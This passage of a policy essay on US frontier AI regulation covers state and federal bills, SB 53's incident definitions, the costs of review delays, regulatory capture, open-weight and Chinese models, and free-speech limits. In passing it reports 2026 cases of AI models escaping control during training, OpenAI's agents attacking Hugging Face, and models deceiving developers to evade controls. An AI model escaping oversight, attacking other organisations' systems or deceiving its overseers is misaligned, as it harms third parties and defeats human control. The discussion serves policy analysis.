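All three December proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, which is a sharp change. For most of the previous two years, the main obstacle to a federal law had been the dispute over whether it should displace (preempt) state laws.

A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Suppose a federal law required incident reports within five days and New York required them within three. If the federal rule is a floor, Halden has to report within three days. If it is a ceiling, New York's rule has no effect and Halden can take five. Congress can also block state rules without setting a federal one, which would leave nobody regulating the subject.

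In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so California's SB 53 took effect on schedule a few weeks later. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light federal law that would preempt existing and future state AI laws.

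The June draft proposed barring states from regulating AI development for three years in exchange for federal rules for frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to accept preemption. LawAI, a research group on AI law, notes that Trahan attributed her support to the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos. The July bill narrowed the preemption, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains, and Trahan's latest version drops it for stronger state laws.

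The Senate considered the same trade in September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators had drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Two days later, ARI and 19 other organisations told Senate leaders not to eliminate strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards".

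A leaked draft bill from Anthropic made advocates of strict rules still more suspicious of such trades. Politico published it on 16 October, after the company had circulated it to lawmakers. In an opinion article, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. Many other safety advocates also objected, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The episode is also a reason to compare a company's general support for regulation with the text it gives to legislators.

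The strongest case for preemption is against conflicting technical standards. A model is the same in every state, so fifty different rules about how to train or test it would make little sense, and the strictest state could end up deciding for the whole country. So far, the states' frontier laws conflict very little. CSIS found the same four duties in all nine sets of rules it compared: write a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. Halden could write one framework for California and New York and keep to the shorter reporting deadline.

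CSIS treats the states as test beds for a future federal law, which seems right for now. Illinois will test whether mandatory audits are workable, while other states do without them. A federal limit on state AI laws would make more sense once there is a federal standard at least as strong as the state laws it replaces. Before then, states would have to give up working rules with only the promise of a federal standard.

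### Do the laws work?

By October 2026 three states had enacted such laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Only California's law has been in force long enough to judge at all, and there is little evidence on it.

The fullest assessment is *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026). They argue that if legislators act before they understand a new risk, they may lock in bad rules, but if they wait for good evidence, the harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to avoid both problems by making companies produce the evidence. It lets them design their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, and gives the state ways to check their claims.

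By that standard, SB 53 has achieved the "trust" part more fully than the "verify" part. Companies have published frameworks, but readers can't tell whether a company protects its weights as described, and SB 53 doesn't require an independent check. The Carnegie report calls the law "a critical first step" but concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

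One of the paper's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports under SB 53. The recommendations don't obviously favour either employer, and each one would mean more work for both.

Incident reporting under SB 53 is weak because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. It lists four kinds. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

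The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. It could qualify only under the last heading, and OpenAI's lawyers could dispute each part of that. So California's frontier AI law may not have clearly required anyone to report the most alarming AI incident of the year, even though the company responsible is based in the state. The EU's code fits such an attack better because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches, but it would apply only if the AI Act covers models under test. California could fix this by adding any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems to its definition of a reportable incident.

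If the allegation in the state's lawsuit is right, OpenAI told state investigators about far more losses of control than it had listed publicly. That suggests officials learn more by demanding answers than by waiting for reports.

It is also hard to show that SB 53 changed how companies behave. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. The leading developers had published safety frameworks before 2026, so those frameworks are not evidence that the law had an effect. The law is more likely to matter by making frameworks harder to abandon. A company could have dropped its framework freely in 2024, but it would now face enforcement by the attorney general. Newcomers that grow past the revenue threshold will also have to write frameworks they might otherwise have skipped.

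SB 53 was in force throughout the escapes of April to July 2026 and did not prevent them. A disclosure law is meant more to inform later rules than to stop a particular accident, so the escapes aren't a fair test of it. Still, nobody can yet identify a harm that one of these laws has averted. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents that developers report to it. If the first summary contains almost nothing about 2026, that will be good evidence that California's definition of an incident is too narrow.

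## What would rules cost, and how could they be misused?

California's disclosure law has no proven benefit yet, but it costs developers little. Stricter rules could do more good and more damage. Most objections to them came up in 2024, when California nearly enacted a much tougher law.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

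Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, also prominent in the field, opposed it. Critics called its wording vague and feared the bill would strengthen the largest companies, though OpenAI opposed it too. Legislators softened the bill and passed it by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

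Newsom complained that the bill selected models by size, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. These complaints support different remedies. If the setting matters most, California should regulate hospitals and power grids that use AI, but if small models are dangerous, the bill should have covered more models.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which still selects models by the computation used in training. The main change was that SB 53 mostly requires disclosure and drops the yearly audits, the shutdown requirement and the duty of care.

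### Delay

A gatekeeper can approve something harmful or useless (a Type I error) or hold back something good (a Type II error). Critics of the US drug regulator, the FDA, think it tries too hard to avoid the first mistake, because newspapers name the victims of a bad drug, while people who die waiting for a good one rarely learn that it could have saved them. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay from a libertarian foundation, calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard". The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, also argues that fear of blame has made the agency too cautious. Sexton, who wants mandatory review of frontier models, concedes that the FDA can take years or even decades. His example is a sunscreen ingredient that it approved in June 2026, after years of use in Europe and Asia.

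The best evidence on strictness is more mixed. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm of approving useless drugs against the harm of rejecting good ones for 25 of the most lethal diseases. Under the usual standard, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing its trial by luck. They calculated that the best level for pancreatic cancer would be 27.9%, because people who are dying without a treatment lose much less from a useless drug than from missing a good one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best level was 1.2%, so the usual standard is too lax. The FDA can therefore be too strict for some diseases and too lax for others, because it applies one standard to diseases with very different stakes.

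The same reasoning supports a separate standard for each hazard. A reviewer should demand much stronger evidence that a model won't help someone make a virus than that it won't write spam. Isakov and colleagues calculated how strong the evidence should be for drugs, but nobody has the data to do the same for AI models.

Reviewing faster has its own risks. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved just before a legal deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff challenged some of the data, and the researchers corrected it but kept their main conclusion. A 30-day review of a model could carry the same risk, since officials who run out of time may approve it without finishing the tests. Ten of the 15 studies in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review,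 mainly measured how long the FDA took, and findings about speed don't necessarily apply to whether the agency approves the right drugs.

Models also have shorter useful lives than drugs. A successful drug may sell for decades, so a ten-month review takes up a small part of its useful life. If a model stays at the frontier for four months, a 30-day review takes up a quarter of that time. But a patient waiting for a new drug may have no other treatment, while someone waiting for a new model can usually keep using the old one. They go without only the improvement, which is small for drafting letters and may be large for finding vulnerabilities before an attacker does.

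The stage at which the review happens matters even more. Suppose a developer finishes a model every four months, and its staff need each model to build the next. A 30-day review before public release makes every model a month late, but the company still finishes 15 models in five years. If staff also have to wait 30 days before using each model, the cycle grows to five months and the company finishes 12. So a review before internal use, which would have been more relevant to the escapes of 2026, can slow progress far more than one before release. Regulators could reduce that delay by letting staff use the model in a sealed environment during the review.

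Nuclear power shows how caution can do harm. In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved construction of new reactors for the first time since 1978. Weak demand and high building costs explain much of that gap, but slow and expensive licensing made it harder to replace coal plants, whose pollution also kills people who never learn the cause. Aviation did better, since US passenger airlines kept adding new aircraft while having no crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025.

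The FAA, the aviation regulator, continues to oversee aircraft after approving them. It can order repairs to aircraft in service or ground them, and independent investigators study each serious accident. A regulator with similar powers over AI models could make its review before release shorter, except for models released with open weights.

### Would rules protect the largest companies?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The companies know more than the officials, care more about each rule than the public does, and may later hire the officials. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in 2023 that licensing frontier models would be a strong force for centralisation. New companies would need permission to compete with established ones, and the board granting it would be "potentially the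 most powerful group in the world".

Rules can also favour large companies without any regulatory capture, because some costs are the same for companies of every size. NuScale, an American company that designs small nuclear reactors, reported spending more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its design for certification. In AI, a 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that setting up the quality management system the AI Act requires for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, would cost €193,000 to €330,000. A thorough review of a frontier model would cost far more.

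If the review cost $20 million a year, it would equal 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million. Other safety costs grow with the company. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, so a developer with a tenth of that computing would pay roughly a tenth as much. Rules that mostly create costs that grow with the company do less to protect large companies from smaller competitors.

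Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, offers some evidence. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors just after the law took effect in 2018. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%. Websites seem to have decided that large suppliers were the safer choice, even though the law didn't create a licence or an approval board. Hospitals and banks might choose AI developers in the same way.

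Exempting small companies solves part of the problem. It spares them the $20 million cost and, if the threshold is high enough, does little to discourage growth. A company about to pass $500 million in revenue would face a new cost of 4% of revenue, which is seldom a reason to stay small. At a $50 million threshold, the same cost would be 40%. But an exemption based on revenue, like the audit threshold in the July FRONTIER Act, could let a dangerous model through, particularly if a small company can train its model on the answers of a larger company's model. It also wouldn't stop customers from preferring reviewed models or large companies from helping to write the tests.

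A better arrangement would exempt developers whose models fall well below a danger threshold, whatever their revenue. When a small developer's model comes close to the threshold, a public body would pay for the tests, as CAISI and AISI already test models with public money. The developer would still have to pay for any safeguards, but there seems to be little reason to let a company release a dangerous model that it is too small to secure.

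Regulatory capture is a real danger with weak rules as well as strict ones. Companies can use their influence to get rules that their rivals can't afford to follow, or rules that barely affect anyone. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, and in 2026 safety advocates attacked Anthropic's leaked draft bill for being too weak. Both kinds of capture have similar remedies: publishing the companies' comments on draft rules, giving small developers and outside researchers a role in writing tests, and limiting how soon officials can go to work for the companies they supervised.

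### Howard's case for regulating uses

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to the paper by Anderljung and colleagues that called for safety standards and possibly licences. Howard's larger argument is about open weights.

Howard argues that nobody can make a general-purpose tool, such as a pen, a computer or an AI model, incapable of harm. If the law required developers to ensure that their models are safe, they could comply only by keeping the weights private and selling access through a restricted interface. The few people with the full model would then have much more power than everyone else. Companies and governments without access would try to steal it, bribe someone who has it, or spend about $100 million to train their own. Howard fears that this would be less safe than open access, because the most ruthless groups would get the technology while the public,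 including most people working on defences, would not.

He would rather regulate uses, as most laws do. A company that puts AI into a risky system, such as a medical one, would be responsible for any resulting harm. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need a safety check first. Governments would also secure dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA.

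Later events support some of this. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly do hold internal models far stronger than the ones they sell, and open weights are one of the few things that limit the resulting gap in power. Open weights also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists other benefits. Users can keep their data private, no supplier can change or withdraw the model, and some safety research is impossible without the weights. Open models are also cheaper, which helps attackers too. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with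 GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The escapes of 2026 happened during training and testing, which undermines Howard's claim that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". He could reply that giving an agent internet access is already a use, and a rule about such connections would fit his approach well. But the developer would have to follow that rule long before any customer did, so the law would still regulate work inside the company.

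Rules about using AI work less well against criminals. A hospital will obey them because it could lose its licence or money, but a ransomware gang abroad doesn't face those losses. In tests by the safety group SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that the testers couldn't finish the hacking test. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks developers "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions.

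Both views can be right, but about different models. Most open models are probably worth having even if some people misuse them. For the few that could help someone break into a hospital's computers or make a virus, the developer should need stronger evidence of safety before publishing the weights than before selling access, because published weights can't be recalled. Z.ai took a small step in this direction with GLM-5.3. It withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

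### Models from other countries

A national review doesn't bind foreign developers. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai published the model. The review might not apply to American open-weight models either, since the White House's voluntary framework reportedly leaves them out.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that it could build complete attacks by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview could about five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but the timing fits other estimates. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 slightly further back, and Epoch AI, the research group that published it, found an average gap of four months in overall capability. If American officials had kept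 Mythos Preview off the market for a year, attackers would have had a similar model for most of that time.

American businesses already depend on such models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 customer support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thought replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take six months.

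The committees' Republican chairmen compare this to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying its cheap equipment, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI will be harder to remove, because companies can copy, alter and rename a model until nobody knows where it came from. They also report that an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

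The comparison with Huawei fits the problem of dependence on Chinese models but not their use in crime, since the attacker in South Korea didn't need any American company to adopt one. Airbnb and DoorDash run the models themselves, have no contract with the Chinese developers and have paid them nothing. The committees accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of user data going to China. However, a hidden flaw in the model could still do damage, and later versions may come with stricter licences.

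*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the committees' 12 recommendations. They include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and requiring an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The list would be useful even without a ban, because the models are free and so spending figures can't show who uses them.

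The committees also want the United States to build its own open models, because they found no American alternative that matched the Chinese ones on price and performance. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote such models (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026), and in December a software trade group asked lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). The lack of an American alternative is the strongest practical argument against a broad American ban on open weights, because businesses would still want cheap models they can adapt, and more of them would get those models from China. A narrow limit on dangerous abilities would do much less harm, since companies like Airbnb don't need a booking assistant with hacking abilities.

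A short review can be worthwhile even when a similar foreign model is only months away, as long as defenders can use the new model in the meantime.

### The race with China

Opponents of rules often argue that if American developers slow down, China will take the lead and gain the military and economic advantages of the best AI. The American lead is small. Yusuf Mahmood told the House select committee in April 2026 that China was generally thought to be about seven months behind. According to The News, a congressional advisory body concluded that open models let Chinese developers innovate close to the frontier despite limited access to advanced chips.

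How much a rule endangers a seven-month lead depends on what it delays. A 30-day review before public release shortens American customers' lead by a month but leaves the developers' internal lead unchanged, and the military can still use the model early. A 30-day wait before internal use is more serious. In the example above, it stretched each four-month cycle to five months, so the company made only four months of progress every five months. If Chinese developers kept their old pace, they would gain a month every five months and catch up in a little under three years.

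That last assumption is doubtful. According to the House committees, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. If much of China's progress depends on this copying, slower progress by American developers would slow the Chinese developers too, and selling a new model without delay gives them something new to copy. Stolen weights would help them even more. A rule that made developers guard their weights properly could therefore protect the American lead, although it would cost money and inconvenience staff.

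Chinese developers also face rules, but China's tests of public chatbots mostly concern content, so they are weak evidence that China would accept limits on dangerous abilities. A Chinese official who wanted to avoid such limits could make the same race argument. If both governments use it, neither will require precautions that both would prefer, and a model that escapes in either country would be a danger to both.

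The argument about China is therefore a good reason to keep reviews short and to delay development only when there is a specific danger, but it hardly counts against security requirements, incident reports or tests that run alongside other work.

### Can the government do the job?

CAISI is far too small to review every frontier model. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million a year (ABC News gave $10 million) and proposes $100 million, a figure that also appeared in the original Great American AI Act draft and in a plan from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. The FDA spends roughly $7 billion a year, nearly half of it from company fees, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends about $1 billion. Fees could pay for AI testing too. Five developers paying $20 million each would cover the $100 million, but CAISI's income shouldn't depend on how many models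 it approves.

A regulator without enough expertise tends to rely on the company. The FAA had long let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on Boeing's own aircraft. It certified the 737 MAX in 2017 without fully understanding a new flight control system, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Congress tightened the certification rules in 2020. If an agency with decades of experience could miss a flaw in an aircraft, a small office could easily miss a dangerous ability in a model that even its developer doesn't fully understand. An official approval might then be worse than none, because hospitals and banks would trust it.

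Even some supporters of approval think the government isn't ready for it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for an approval system, sets out several steps that should come before the government applies one to frontier models. Until then, the government could require tests, reports and outside audits without vouching that a model is safe.

Favouritism, a serious worry since the order against Claude Fable 5, is harder to fix with money. Private verifiers would help only a little. Sexton points out that under the July FRONTIER Act, a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary would still decide whether to restrict the model. The verifier would add only an expert opinion and some delay to a politician's decision. Courts offer better protection, especially if models count as speech.

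### Are models protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from restricting freedom of speech. Developers could challenge a release rule under it by arguing that model weights are speech, as computer code sometimes is, or that a model's answers are. Several older cases are relevant.

| Case | What the court decided | What it could mean for AI rules |
|---|---|---|
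| *Freedman v. Maryland* (Supreme Court, 1965) | A film censor must decide quickly, and a court must review a ban promptly | A licensing law might need deadlines and fast appeals |
| *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (Ninth Circuit, 1999) | Requiring a licence to publish encryption code abroad was unconstitutional | Licensing open weights might be too |
| *Junger v. Daley* (Sixth Circuit, 2000) | Source code is protected, because programmers use it to exchange ideas | Weights might be protected as well |
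| *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (Second Circuit, 2001) | The government may restrict code because of what it does | A rule about hacking ability has a good chance |
| *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Ninth Circuit, 2024) | California probably couldn't force social media companies to report on how they handle certain kinds of content | Some disclosure rules may be vulnerable |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (Florida district court, 2025) | The judge wasn't yet prepared to treat a chatbot's answers as speech | The status of a model's answers is unsettled |

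*Bernstein* seems the most favorable case for developers, but it is a weak precedent. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before they did. Weights also differ from encryption code, which the judges in *Junger* protected because programmers can read it to learn how it works. Nobody can read a trillion numbers that way, but researchers do learn from studying weights, so the argument that weights are protected speech has some basis.

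*Corley* is probably the better guide. The judges agreed that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at what the program did. A rule that restricts a model because it can break into a hospital network is also aimed at what the model does. Courts would be much more suspicious of a rule against models that produce persuasive political messages, because it would be aimed at ideas. Copying the "harmful manipulation" category in the EU's code into American law would therefore be legally risky, while tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons would be fairly safe.

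Disclosure laws such as SB 53 are not automatically easier to defend in court than licensing. In *X Corp.*, the judges objected that California was making companies give opinions on contested subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. A requirement to report facts, such as a break-in or the result of a hacking test, should be easier to defend than a requirement to explain what a company considers harmful.

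Free-speech law also helps prevent favouritism. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August partly because the government had punished it for criticism, and the same principle would protect a developer from an official who blocked a model out of spite. The developer would have to prove the motive, though, which is much easier if the law requires officials to give written reasons. If a court treated a release licence as a restriction on speech, *Freedman* would require a short deadline, a government justification for any refusal, and a quick decision from a judge, which together make up most of what a fair process needs.
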